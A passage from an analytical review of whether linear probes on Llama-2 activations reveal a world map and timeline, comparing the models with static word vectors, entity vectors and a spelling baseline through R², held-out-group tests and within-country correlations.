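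Barenholtz leaves out names with no word in the word vectors' vocabulary, so GloVe and fastText are scored on only part of the test set. If the missing places were predicted at the average position, GloVe's 0.50 would fall to about 0.42 and fastText's 0.59 to about 0.54, assuming those places are as spread out as the rest. Llama-2 covers every name because its tokenizer can handle any string. Testing it on only the names that GloVe covers barely changes its score, which is still 0.88 for both coordinates.

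A name also counts as covered even if only one of its words is in the vocabulary. A station in a town that is missing from the vocabulary still counts because "station" is a common word, but the average then contains nothing about the town. This lowers the word vectors' scores, and a larger vocabulary would fix it without any processing of context.

The score for static word vectors also depends on which vectors are used. fastText scores 0.09 higher than GloVe on places and 0.08 higher on year of death. Coverage can't explain most of the gap, because fastText keeps most of its lead when both have to predict the same names. Capital letters may explain some of it. Barenholtz looks up GloVe's vectors in lower case, so Nice in France shares its vector with the adjective, whereas Word2Vec and fastText distinguish the two. A language model should be compared with the best word vectors available,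 so fastText is a fairer baseline than GloVe.

### Text, vector length and word order

Llama-2 learned from more than 300 times as much text as GloVe and about 20 times as much as Word2Vec. If word vectors trained on that much text also scored 0.88, processing names in context would not explain the gap. Nobody has trained such vectors and tested them on these names, but the available comparisons suggest that more text alone would not close the gap, and that the kind of text matters at least as much as the amount. Word2Vec learned from about 17 times as much text as GloVe but scored only 0.06 higher on places. It scored 0.08 lower on year of death, probably because newspapers rarely mention people who died in 1300.

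Llama-2-7B's input embeddings, which were learned from all of the model's training text, scored about the same as fastText when averaged over the tokens in a name. This isn't quite a fair test of whether more text helps, because the embeddings represent word fragments and fastText's vectors represent whole words. But it shows that training on a very large body of text doesn't guarantee token vectors that let a probe place a name accurately.

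The input embeddings have as many dimensions as the later activations but score no better than fastText, so the number of dimensions alone can't produce a score near 0.88.

Barenholtz controls for vector length by reducing the activations to 300 principal components, computed from the training names, before fitting the probe. This puts the language model at a disadvantage, because principal components keep the directions along which the activations vary most, whether or not those directions relate to place or date. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several components mainly separated the types of entity in a dataset, such as cities from natural landmarks. The 300 components are therefore not the 300 numbers that best predict location, and a lower score after compression would not prove that the extra length had inflated the original score.

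Heinzerling and Inui's check avoids this weakness because it finds the directions that best predict the target. For year of death, their predictor reached a fit of 0.82 on Llama-2-7B and needed only 11 directions for its best fit. Although their entities came from a separate Wikidata sample and they predicted the model's own answers, the 0.82 is close to the scores from the released figures. They got 0.84 for Llama-2-13B and 0.80 for Mistral 7B, but only 0.61 for Falcon 7B. The samples differ, so these scores aren't directly comparable with fastText's 0.57, but the gap between language models and word vectors evidently depends a lot on which language model is used.

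Averaging is as much of a handicap for word vectors as for input embeddings, so Barenholtz calls his scores a lower bound on what word associations can support. Treating common phrases as single words does little to raise the scores. Word2Vec has separate vectors for phrases such as "New York", and replacing them with averages of the individual words changes R² by at most 0.01. Few of the 39,585 places may have a phrase vector, or the average may already be a good substitute for those that do.

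### One vector per place or person

Several places share a name such as "Dallas County", and an average of word vectors can't represent any one of them. To separate this problem from the quality of the associations, Barenholtz uses static entity vectors, which represent specific places and people instead of words. The vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, an open tool, and were trained on the English Wikipedia of April 2018. Dallas County in Iowa and Dallas County in Texas have separate articles, so each has its own vector.

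Yamada, Asai and colleagues (2018), in *Wikipedia2Vec*, describe the training. Every word and every article has a vector V, which the probe later receives, and a second vector U, which only the training uses. The probability of finding item c in the context of item o is

P(c | o) = exp(V_o · U_c) / Σ exp(V_o · U_c′)

with the sum over all the items that could have occurred instead. Training adjusts the vectors to make three kinds of context more probable, by minimizing

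−Σ log P(nearby word | word) − Σ log P(word near a link | linked article) − Σ log P(neighbouring article | article)

The first term is ordinary Word2Vec. The second trains each article's vector to predict the words on either side of links to that article. The third trains it to predict neighbouring articles, where two articles are neighbours if either links to the other. The vector for Dallas County, Iowa, would be trained to predict words near links to its article, and also articles such as the one on Iowa.

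Wikipedia contributors usually link only the first mention of a name on a page. Wikipedia2Vec therefore adds links to later mentions, and to any name that can refer to only one article.

No network processes the name, and each entity vector has 300 numbers, like the word vectors. Barenholtz matched the places to articles by their names and the people by their Wikidata identifiers. Vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures. These are the scores on test names that have one:

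| Representation | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Year of death R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| fastText, average over the name | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

(Barenholtz trained the entity probe only on names with an entity vector. The GloVe, fastText and Pythia scores here come from probes that he trained on all the training names GloVe covers.)

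The entity vectors close about two thirds of the gap between fastText and Llama-2-7B on latitude, three fifths on longitude and nine tenths on year of death. They also outperform Pythia-2.8B on year of death. Barenholtz concludes that much of the language models' remaining advantage reflects identifying which entity a name refers to. As a control, he averages Wikipedia2Vec's own word vectors over each name, so the two sets of vectors share the same training text and differ only in whether they represent words or entities.

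This result is further evidence that neither the amount of text nor the length of the vectors explains the original gap. English Wikipedia was only part of the 3.3 billion words used to train BERT in 2018. A few billion words and 300 numbers per entity are therefore enough for an R² of about 0.8, as long as each vector belongs to the right entity.

For places, though, R² understates the gap between the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B. The entity vectors' median error is 2,448 km, 3.2 times Llama-2-7B's 758 km. R² doesn't reflect this difference well because it depends on squared errors, so the largest errors dominate it. The entity vectors leave about twice as much variance unexplained as Llama-2-7B does, which would make their errors about 1.4 times as large if both sets of errors followed the same pattern. The larger ratio between the medians means that Llama-2-7B puts most places fairly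 near their true positions and gets a minority badly wrong, while the entity vectors are moderately wrong about a great many. A language model would produce such errors if it recognized most of the places and had little information about the rest.

Barenholtz's claim that the entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates probably has the same limitation. In his random split, Pythia's median errors were 5 degrees of latitude and 13 of longitude, or about 550 km north to south and, at the latitude of Madrid, about 1,100 km east to west. These two medians don't determine the median distance exactly, but it is very likely well below 2,448 km. The entity vectors do match Pythia in R², the measure that Gurnee and Tegmark's headline claim depends on, but that doesn't show that they locate a typical place as accurately.

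### What the entity vectors get for free

The entity vectors have an advantage over any probe on a language model because each is matched to an identifier that settles which person is meant. Barenholtz gives Llama-2-7B only the name, so two people with the same name produce identical activations and the probe must predict the same year of death for both. The probe can therefore score lower even if Llama-2-7B encodes both dates perfectly.

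Wikipedia2Vec has a dictionary of the articles that each name can refer to, so a researcher could use it to restrict the comparison to names with a single meaning. The entity vectors would then have no advantage from identifying which entity a name refers to, and any change in the gap between the entity vectors and the word vectors would show how much that advantage had contributed.

The missing entities are another advantage. They are harder for every method that can attempt them:

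| Representation | Latitude R², with / without entity vector | Longitude R², with / without | Year of death R², with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| fastText | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.57 | 0.73 / 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.68 |

Barenholtz notes that the drop is of similar size for GloVe, fastText and the two language models, and infers that leaving out the harder names doesn't distort the comparison. That is a fair argument about those four, but it can't cover the entity vectors, which have no score on 695 of the 6,690 test places and 2,606 of the 7,316 test figures. Even if Wikipedia2Vec did produce a vector for an obscure person with hardly any links, the vector would be poor.

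The effect of these gaps can be estimated for the figures, because Barenholtz reports the standard deviation of death years for those with an entity vector (482 years) and those without (396 years). If the entity probe guessed the average year for everyone it can't represent, its R² over all 7,316 figures would be about 0.58. If it fell back on fastText's average for those people, its R² would be about 0.71. The same arithmetic gives 0.78 for Llama-2-7B, which matches its actual score. So the near tie on year of death holds for the better-known people, but a static method covering the whole list would still be clearly behind Llama-2-7B.

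The entity vectors are also trained on Wikipedia, and the places come from Wikipedia too, through DBpedia. Almost every place therefore has an article, and the minimum of 5,000 page views makes it likely that other articles link to it. Language models were almost certainly trained on Wikipedia as well, but as a small part of a much larger and messier mixture. However, the most obvious kind of leak is absent, because Wikipedia2Vec ignores tables and infoboxes, the summary boxes where an article typically lists coordinates and dates.

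Dates can also enter entity vectors in other ways. A biography usually opens with the person's name followed by the years of birth and death. If the name can refer to only one article, Wikipedia2Vec turns it into a link, and the words next to it become training data for that person's vector. Links between articles may matter even more. Wikipedia's article for each year links to notable people who died that year. Since a link in either direction makes two articles neighbours, the Duke of Wellington's vector is trained to predict the article on 1852, the year he died. A probe on such vectors would partly recover dates that Wikipedia's editors had already attached to the people. Links between a village and its district could similarly add information about the village's location.

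Nobody seems to have tested how much these links contribute, but they clearly affect the vectors. Yamada and colleagues compared similarities between entity vectors with human judgments of how closely the entities are related. The rank correlation was 0.71 with the full method and 0.61 without the link network. They also released English vectors trained without the link network, so repeating Barenholtz's comparison on those would take little work.

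If the entity vectors still scored 0.8 without the link network, the words around a name would be enough to roughly date and locate most well-known entities, as the argument from word associations requires. If the score fell to 0.65, much of their apparent success would come from a hand-built reference work, and the vectors would be closer to a compressed encyclopedia than to a record of which words occur together.

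### Untested datasets and independent checks

Static vectors remain untested on four of the six released datasets: places in the United States, places in New York City, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of news headlines. The largest model in Barenholtz's comparison is Llama-2-7B. fastText scores 0.32 lower than the published Llama-2-70B result on world places and 0.26 lower on historical figures.

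The headlines would be an especially useful test. A headline has many words to average and isn't the name of an entity, so knowing which article it belongs to can't help. GloVe and Word2Vec were published in 2014 and 2013, before most of these headlines appeared, so their vectors could not have learned which politicians dominated the news in 2018. A probe could still learn this from its training labels, and comparing these vectors with newer ones would show how much of the score came from the vectors and how much from the labels. New York City would also be worth testing, because Llama-2-7B does so poorly there that even a weak baseline might match it.

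Barenholtz has made his code and result files public, but the version of 6 October 2026 is too recent for other researchers to have replicated or criticized it in print. The closest independent support comes from Karkada and colleagues, who also recovered years with a linear probe on word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They decoded the years from the words for the years themselves, such as "1852", and not from the names of people who died in them. Their result confirms that word vectors can contain a timeline, but not the scores of 0.42 to 0.57 on historical figures or the size of Llama-2's lead.

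## What the model adds: the right country and century, or finer order

Llama-2-7B beats the best static word vectors by 0.29 in R² on places and 0.21 on years of death. This lead could come from encoding locations and dates more precisely, or simply from encoding which country each place is in and which century each person died in. Gurnee and Tegmark raised the concern about countries as an objection to their own result.

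### Adding up countries

Gurnee and Tegmark expect Llama-2 to have a feature for each country, a direction in the activations that is on for places in that country and off for all others. If these directions are nearly at right angles, a linear probe can weight each one by its country's latitude and add up the results. The probe then puts every place at the centre of its country. The resulting map looks impressive, even though the model has supplied only the country of each place and the probe has learned where the countries are from its training labels.

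A small example shows how little R² reveals about this. Three countries have their centres at 10°, 30° and 50° north. Each has a town at its centre, one 2° further south and one 2° further north. The model's activation for a town consists of three numbers, one per country, with a 1 for the right country and a 0 for the others. The best linear probe is

ŷ = 10x₁ + 30x₂ + 50x₃

It predicts the same latitude for all three towns in a country. The squared distances of the nine towns from their mean latitude of 30° add up to 2,424, and the probe's squared errors add up to 24, so R² is 1 − 24/2,424 = 0.99. Other arrangements of the towns inside each country hardly change the score:

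| Predicted latitudes inside each country | R² | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 1.00 | 1 |
| All at the centre | 0.99 | none |
| In reverse order | 0.96 | −1 |

A probe that turns every country upside down still scores 0.96.

### Leaving out one country at a time

If the country features are independent, a probe can't place a country missing from its training data, because that country's feature was never on and so has no weight. In the example, a probe trained without the northernmost country would predict 20° for that country's towns, the average latitude of the other two countries, but the towns are actually at about 50°.

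Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained a series of probes, each with one block of the data missing, and tested them on that block. They again measured proximity error, the share of predictions closer to a place than its own. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B:

| Dataset | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | one country | 0.071 | 0.170 |
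| US places | one state | 0.144 | 0.192 |
| New York City places | one borough | 0.331 | 0.473 |
| Historical figures | one century | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Songs, films and books | one decade | 0.147 | 0.158 |
| News headlines | one year | 0.258 | 0.264 |

The error on world places more than doubles when the country is missing. Llama-2-70B, with ten times as many parameters, does no better than 0.164.

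Gurnee and Tegmark compare these errors with 0.5, the score of random predictions. That standard is lenient, because independent country features would put every unseen country near the average of the training places, which is a better guess than random. Always guessing the centre would give a proximity error of about 0.29 for places spread evenly over a disc, and about 0.38 for dates spread evenly along a line. Llama-2-7B's 0.170 on unseen countries still beats this baseline, though by less than the comparison with 0.5 suggests, but its 0.473 on unseen New York boroughs does not. For historical figures, holding out a whole century makes almost no difference to the error, so independent features for each century can't explain the result.

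Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the probe's predictions for unseen countries. The probe tended to put a country in the right direction from the centre of the training data, but not in the right place. They call this "weak evidence" that the model has learned features for location and that the probe memorizes how to convert these into degrees. They add that the result doesn't fully rule out membership features, since these could form a hierarchy that doesn't follow national borders.

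This caveat is serious because a handful of yes-or-no features can produce the pattern in the plots without any map. Suppose that, in the three-country example, the model also has a feature that is on for both northern countries, such as a shared language. A probe trained without the northernmost country learns from the middle one to associate this feature with being further north. With a small ridge penalty, it predicts about 23° for the missing country instead of 20°. As in the plots, the prediction moves in the right direction but falls far short of the true value, here 50°.

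Gurnee and Tegmark did not run this test on static word vectors. The vectors for Danish towns presumably resemble those for Swedish towns, so a probe trained on such vectors without any Danish towns might also place Denmark in roughly the right direction.

### Leaving out a whole continent

Barenholtz did test static vectors on missing groups, but he left out far more at once. For places he removed one of five continents at a time. For historical figures he divided the death years into five consecutive blocks with about equal numbers of people and removed one block at a time. He then pooled the predictions for the missing groups and computed one R² for each target:

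| Representation | Latitude, random split | Latitude, unseen continents | Longitude, random split | Longitude, unseen continents | Year of death, random split | Year of death, unseen periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 | −0.52 | 0.55 | −0.89 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | – | −0.03 | – | −0.68 | – | −0.27 |
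| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 | −0.31 | 0.79 | −0.74 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

Every representation fails on unseen continents. GloVe's median errors for Oceania are 61° of latitude and 168° of longitude. Errors that large towards Britain and America would place Sydney near the Canary Islands. We would expect this if the vectors mostly reflect that people write about Australia in English.

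Although Llama-2-7B's scores for unseen continents are negative, its predictions are probably about as good as ignoring the names and guessing the average of the training places, and not much worse. That guess would also score below 0, because leaving out a continent moves the average away from it. With five continents of equal size and all the variation between them, each continent would be 1.25 times as far from the average of the other four as from the average of all five, so the guess would score 1 − 1.25² = −0.56.

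A model could also fail the longitude test even if it contained a perfect globe, on which every place has three coordinates, x, y and z, and z points to the North Pole. A linear probe trained only on places between 0° and 180° east would learn that longitude increases as x decreases. Since x is 0 at both 90° east and 90° west, the probe would predict 90° east for a place near Memphis, an error of 180°. Llama-2-7B's median longitude error of 152.5° for the unseen Americas is therefore consistent with either a globe or no map.

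A probe can predict positions on a globe directly. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a newer model, using the places from the 2023 study. Predicted positions were on average 535 miles (about 860 km) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. Repeating the continent test with globe positions would remove the problem with longitude.

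Latitude doesn't have this problem, because z increases with latitude all over the globe. A probe trained without Europe is still trained on many northern places in Canada and Asia. Yet for Llama-2-7B, the median latitude error for European places was 34.4°, roughly the difference in latitude between Paris and the Sahel. This is evidence against a single direction that encodes latitude the same way everywhere.

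The language models do better on the missing periods. The earliest and latest blocks require the probe to extrapolate, but the three middle ones have training examples on both sides. On these, Llama-2-7B's median errors were 133, 108 and 97 years, compared with GloVe's 174, 156 and 183. Both language models also beat the entity vectors, which match Llama-2-7B when the split is random. Barenholtz concludes that no representation generalizes well to missing groups, which is fair for continents but understates the language models' advantage on these periods.

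### The share of the variance between groups

To see where the ordinary scores come from, Barenholtz first measured how much of the variance lies between groups. This share is

η² = Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where n_g is the number of items in group g, ȳ_g is the group's mean and ȳ is the mean of all items. In the three-country example it is 2,400/2,424, or 0.99. For the real places it is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, with countries as the groups. For the figures it is 0.996, with centuries as the groups.

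He then scored an oracle, a predictor given only each item's true group. The country oracle predicts the average coordinates of the training places in the same country and gets an R² of 0.96. The century oracle gets 1.00 to two decimals. Even an oracle given only whether a person died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 gets 0.80, slightly more than Llama-2-7B's 0.78.

Predictions with the same R² can still differ in how accurate their dates are. The figures who died after 1400 are spread fairly evenly over six centuries, so dating them all to the middle of that period would typically be off by about 150 years. Llama-2-7B's median error over all the figures is 95 years.

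Since R² hardly registers order inside groups, Barenholtz measured it separately. He subtracted each group's mean from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left:

| Representation | Within continents, latitude / longitude | Within countries, latitude / longitude | Within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.05 |
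| Pythia-2.8B | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Oracle that knows the country | 0.92 / 0.82 | – | – |

Llama-2-7B orders places within continents much better than the word vectors do, but the oracle, which has no order inside countries, does better still. Barenholtz concludes from this that the language models' gain is mostly coarse sorting into the right country or century, which richer word associations could be expected to improve. When he also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the item's true group, which removes all order inside groups, Llama-2-7B's R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, and from 0.78 to 0.94 for year of death.

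### What a blurred timeline would score

The figures for centuries can't support this conclusion, because a timeline without any century groups would produce the same numbers. Suppose a probe's predictions are a blurred copy of the true years, with the same amount of blur everywhere. If w is the share of variance inside groups, or 1 − η², the expected within-group correlation is

r = √( wR² / (wR² + 1 − R²) )

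Two people who died in the same century are at most 100 years apart, so a blur of a few hundred years hides most of the order between them. The table compares this expectation with the correlations that Barenholtz measured:

| Representation | Year of death, expected / measured | Latitude, expected / measured | Longitude, expected / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.18 / 0.05 |
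| Word2Vec | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.42 / 0.23 |

For year of death, the match is almost exact, and the replacement test also fits. Averaging over a century removes the blur but leaves the predictions pulled towards the overall mean. This would raise an R² of 0.78 to about 0.95, and the measured value is 0.94. So "placing figures in the right century" is another way of describing a more accurate timeline. The between-century share of 0.996 follows from cutting nearly 3,000 years into 100-year slices, so it isn't a discovery about historical figures either.

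For places, however, every representation gives a worse order within countries than a uniform blur would, so country membership does seem to have a special role. The shortfall is proportionally larger for GloVe, which reaches about a third of the expected correlation for latitude, than for Llama-2-7B, which reaches about three quarters.

This difference between dates and places makes sense in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, which assumes that only distance matters. Nothing in everyday writing separates 1799 from 1801, but nearby towns on opposite sides of a national border may have different languages, governments and newspapers.

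One of the controls for vector length is also consistent with their theory, in which the smallest components carry the finest detail. When Barenholtz reduced Llama-2-7B's activations to their 300 largest components, R² for latitude fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, but the within-country correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.29.

### Subtracting what static vectors predict

Correlations within groups describe the probe's output. Barenholtz subtracted parts of the activations and fitted new probes to the rest to find out what the activations themselves share with static vectors.

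The first removal takes out everything that static vectors can predict:

1. Fit a linear map B from the static vectors S to the activations A, using only the training names.
2. Use the map to predict the activations of every name, SB.
3. Subtract the prediction, which leaves A − SB.
4. Fit a new probe to A − SB and score it on the test names.

The subtraction removes at most a third of the variance in the activations but most of the probe's score. Llama-2-7B's R² on places falls from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors and the coordinate. Its R² on year of death falls from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33.

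Barenholtz ran two controls. He removed random directions with the same share of the variance to test whether any large subtraction would damage the probe. He also repeated the procedure with static vectors assigned to the wrong names to test whether the procedure itself did damage. Neither control changed the scores much.

The test adds less than these large drops suggest. In an ordinary regression without a penalty, the scores satisfy an identity on the training data:

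R²(S and A together) = R²(S) + R²(A − SB)

Barenholtz also found that adding static vectors to the activations raises R² by at most 0.01, so the combined R² is about 0.88 for latitude. Subtracting GloVe's 0.47 leaves 0.41, and subtracting Word2Vec's 0.54 leaves 0.34, close to the range he found. The informative result is therefore the 0.01, which means that the activations already contain practically everything a linear probe can learn about location or date from static vectors.

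As Barenholtz points out, both representations contain country and century, so this removal can't show whether they share anything finer.

### Subtracting the country

For the next removal, he replaced the static vectors with group labels. Each place gets a list of zeros with a single 1 for its country, and each person gets one for their century. He predicted the activations from these labels and subtracted the predictions, which is roughly the same as subtracting each group's average activation. This removed a fifth to a quarter of the variance for places and under 4% for people. R² fell to 0.01 or less on every target in both models.

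That collapse looks like strong evidence that the probe depended entirely on group membership, but it has to happen. Once every country has the same average activation, a linear probe can't tell the countries apart. The most it could still explain is the variance inside countries, which is 4% for latitude and 3% for longitude. The interesting question is how well the new probe orders places inside countries, and here the result is surprising:

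| What the new probe receives | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude | Pythia-2.8B, latitude / longitude | Llama-2-7B, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Group removed | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Group and random directions removed | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Group and static structure removed | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.03 |

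These are all within-group correlations. Removing country information makes the probe much better at ordering places within a country. In Pythia-2.8B, the correlation for longitude rises from 0.12 to 0.49.

For the last row, Barenholtz also removed the group averages from the static vectors, then subtracted whatever the remaining static structure could predict. This lowered Llama-2-7B's correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same variance barely changed them. Static vectors therefore share some of the model's order within countries, but most of that order remains after their contribution is removed. Within centuries, there is little order, and static vectors account for nearly all of it.

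### Why the ordinary probe does worse

A ridge probe minimizes total squared error, and at least 96% of the variance in coordinates lies between countries. The probe will therefore use any direction that helps to separate countries, even one that scrambles the predicted positions of towns within them.

We can see this by giving the model in the three-country example two numbers for each town. The number u is the latitude of the country's centre plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3°, and v is the town's exact distance north or south of the centre. The probe has to use u to tell the countries apart, so it predicts roughly u + v, which includes the random error in u. The within-country correlation is then only about 0.5, even though v is exact. After the country averages have been removed, u contains only the random error, so the new probe can give u zero weight, and the correlation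 rises to 1.

The low figures for the full activations therefore partly reflect what the probe was fitted to do. The figures of 0.35 and 0.23 considerably understate how much information Llama-2-7B's activations contain about where places lie within their countries. Barenholtz's claim that every representation orders places poorly within countries is true of the ordinary probes but not of the activations.

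The comparison with static vectors needs the same correction. Barenholtz doesn't report a refitted probe on the static vectors alone, so we shouldn't compare Llama-2-7B's 0.55 with GloVe's 0.06. We can make a rough estimate from the drop in the last row of the table. Squared correlations measure shares of variance, and for latitude, removing the static structure lowers the share from 0.54² to 0.46², a loss of about 0.08. If the activations contain everything the static vectors do, a refitted probe on the static vectors would have a correlation of about √0.08, or 0.28. The same calculation gives 0.34 for longitude, and the results for Pythia-2.8B give nearly the same numbers. Refitted probes on static vectors would probably also order places inside countries much better than the ordinary probes do, though still much less well than those on Llama-2-7B.

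The objection about country features also applies to states and provinces, so better order inside countries isn't proof of a map either. A probe could get the order of American places roughly right by adding up features like "is in Texas" and "is in Minnesota". For names like "Iowa's Dallas County", it could learn much of the order from the tokens alone. Removing state and province averages as well, and scoring token counts the same way, would show how much of the 0.55 depends on state and province features or on tokens.

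### Whether "coarse sorting" describes the gain

Most of Llama-2-7B's gain in R² on places comes from putting them nearer to the right country. So much of the variance is between countries that a gain of 0.29 could hardly come from anything else. This doesn't show that the model lacks finer order, because even perfect order within countries would barely change R².

The gain looks more substantial in kilometres. The entity vectors' median error is 2,448 km, more than three times Llama-2-7B's. That distance is greater than the width of most countries, so the vectors must often put a place in the wrong part of its continent. Their within-country correlations are also lower, at 0.25 and 0.11 compared with 0.36 and 0.24. Llama-2-7B's smaller errors are mostly an improvement at the scale of countries and regions, which may be coarse but is enough for a world map.

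Asking the model which country each place is in would help test the coarse-sorting account more directly. jacob_drori did this before fitting the globe and removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because Llama-3-8B-Instruct named the wrong country, so the average error of 860 km covers only places whose country the model named correctly. If most of the remaining errors come from misplaced countries, the average error should be much higher for the removed places. The post doesn't report that average, or the average error of an oracle that puts every place at the centre of its country. A globe probe that clearly beat this oracle in kilometres would have to contain some order within countries.

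Larger models also improve unevenly. In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) probed many models, from very small ones up to Llama-2, on the same places around the world. The average error fell on every continent as models grew, but the gap between continents did not close significantly. The Gini coefficient of the errors across countries rose with model size. This coefficient is 0 when every country has the same error and approaches 1 when a few countries account for nearly all of it.

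To look for a cause, Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the text used to train Pythia. Errors tended to be smaller in countries that the text mentions more often, although the correlation was mild and not significant for the smallest model. A place's population made no difference. These results fit both a model that learns to recognize places country by country and one that builds a map from text, because either would do worse where it has less text. The probe also pulls its predictions towards the average training place, which lies in the north, and this may add to the errors in the Southern Hemisphere.

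Country features and a map could also be two stages of the same process. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest searching a model's training checkpoints for a point at which it organizes separate "is in place X" features into a coherent geometry, though they think the change might be gradual. A good way to detect such a geometry is to train a linear probe with one country left out at a time. The country's neighbours stay in the training data, so the probe doesn't have to extrapolate to the other side of the globe. The same test on word and entity vectors is missing. If a probe on those vectors also placed unseen countries with a proximity error near 0.170, Llama-2-7B's success on the test would not be evidence of anything beyond word associations.

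## What the margin over a baseline licenses one to conclude

On the same world places, GloVe scores 0.50 and Llama-2-7B scores 0.88. GloVe therefore reaches 57% of the language model's score, and the language model removes 76% of the error that GloVe leaves. Both summaries are correct, but the first makes the language model's contribution look modest and the second makes it look large, so it should be clear what each one measures.

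### Two ratios from one pair of scores

If R²_B is the baseline's score and R²_M is the model's, the two summaries are

share of the score = R²_B / R²_M

share of the error removed = (R²_M − R²_B) / (1 − R²_B)

Error here means squared error. Removing 76% of it makes the typical error about half as large, since √0.24 is 0.49.

The ratio of the scores and the ratio of the remaining errors differ most when both scores are high. If a baseline scores 0.98 and a model scores 0.99, the baseline has 99% of the model's score, but the model has half the baseline's error. When both scores are low, the ratio of the scores shows the larger gap. A model at 0.20 has twice the score of a baseline at 0.10 but removes only 11% of the baseline's error.

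The table applies both ratios to scores that Barenholtz reports for Llama-2-7B and three baselines. Each row compares the model with one baseline on the same test names. The entity vectors cover fewer and better-known names than the other baselines, so Llama-2-7B's score is slightly higher in those rows. Scores for places are averages of the latitude and longitude scores.

| Baseline | Target | Baseline R² | Llama-2-7B R² | Share of the score | Share of the error removed |
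|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | places | – | – | – | – |
| Average input embedding | places | 0.57 | 0.88 | 64% | 72% |
| GloVe | places | 0.50 | 0.88 | 57% | 76% |
| Entity vectors | places | 0.79 | 0.90 | 88% | 50% |
| Untrained network | year of death | – | – | – | – |
| Average input embedding | year of death | 0.52 | 0.78 | 67% | 54% |
| GloVe | year of death | 0.50 | 0.78 | 64% | 56% |
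| Entity vectors | year of death | 0.80 | 0.82 | 98% | 10% |

Barenholtz resampled whole countries and centuries, and every 95% interval for the margin over GloVe excluded zero, so the choice of countries and centuries in the test set does not explain these margins. The 10% in the last row is much less certain. It comes from rounded scores, and Barenholtz gives the difference as 0.01, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.05.

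The second ratio treats a perfect score as attainable, which it probably isn't, since some names belong to more than one place or person. If the best possible score from the names were 0.95, Llama-2-7B's gain over GloVe would be 0.38 out of a possible 0.45, or 84%. *How High Is 0.6?* calls the distance between a baseline and the best attainable score the headroom. Nobody knows the best attainable score for place names, so the paper sets it to 1, which makes the share of headroom gained equal to the share of error removed.

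The untrained rows are empty because I found no run of an untrained language model on these names. *Position* (2024), a critique of claims about artificial general intelligence, comes closest. It decodes the coordinates of the released world places from the final layer of an untrained network, but the network's inputs included those coordinates, multiplied by 0.5 and with random noise added. The result shows that random layers preserve whatever geographic information they receive, but not how much of that information an untrained Llama-2-7B would get from a name.

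### What spelling alone achieves

There is now a close relative of the missing token count. *How High Is 0.6?* represents each name by counting every sequence of two to four characters in it, and fits three kinds of predictor to those counts: ridge regression, gradient boosting and a small neural network. It keeps whichever does best on validation names and scores that one on the original test names. Nothing in this baseline has learned from text. These are its scores on all six datasets, and the share of its error that the published Llama-2 probes remove:

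| Dataset | Spelling R² | Llama-2-7B R² | Error removed, 7B | Error removed, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 21% | 54% |

In New York City, the spelling baseline scores higher than Llama-2-7B, and Llama-2-70B's score of 0.36 lies within the baseline's 95% interval. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which seems to be enough for the baseline to do this well. The published scores for the city therefore do not support the idea that the models have a map of it, and a larger model's better score may only reflect better use of the same clues. The margin over spelling is largest for songs, films and books, possibly because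 no creator's works appear in both the training and the test names.

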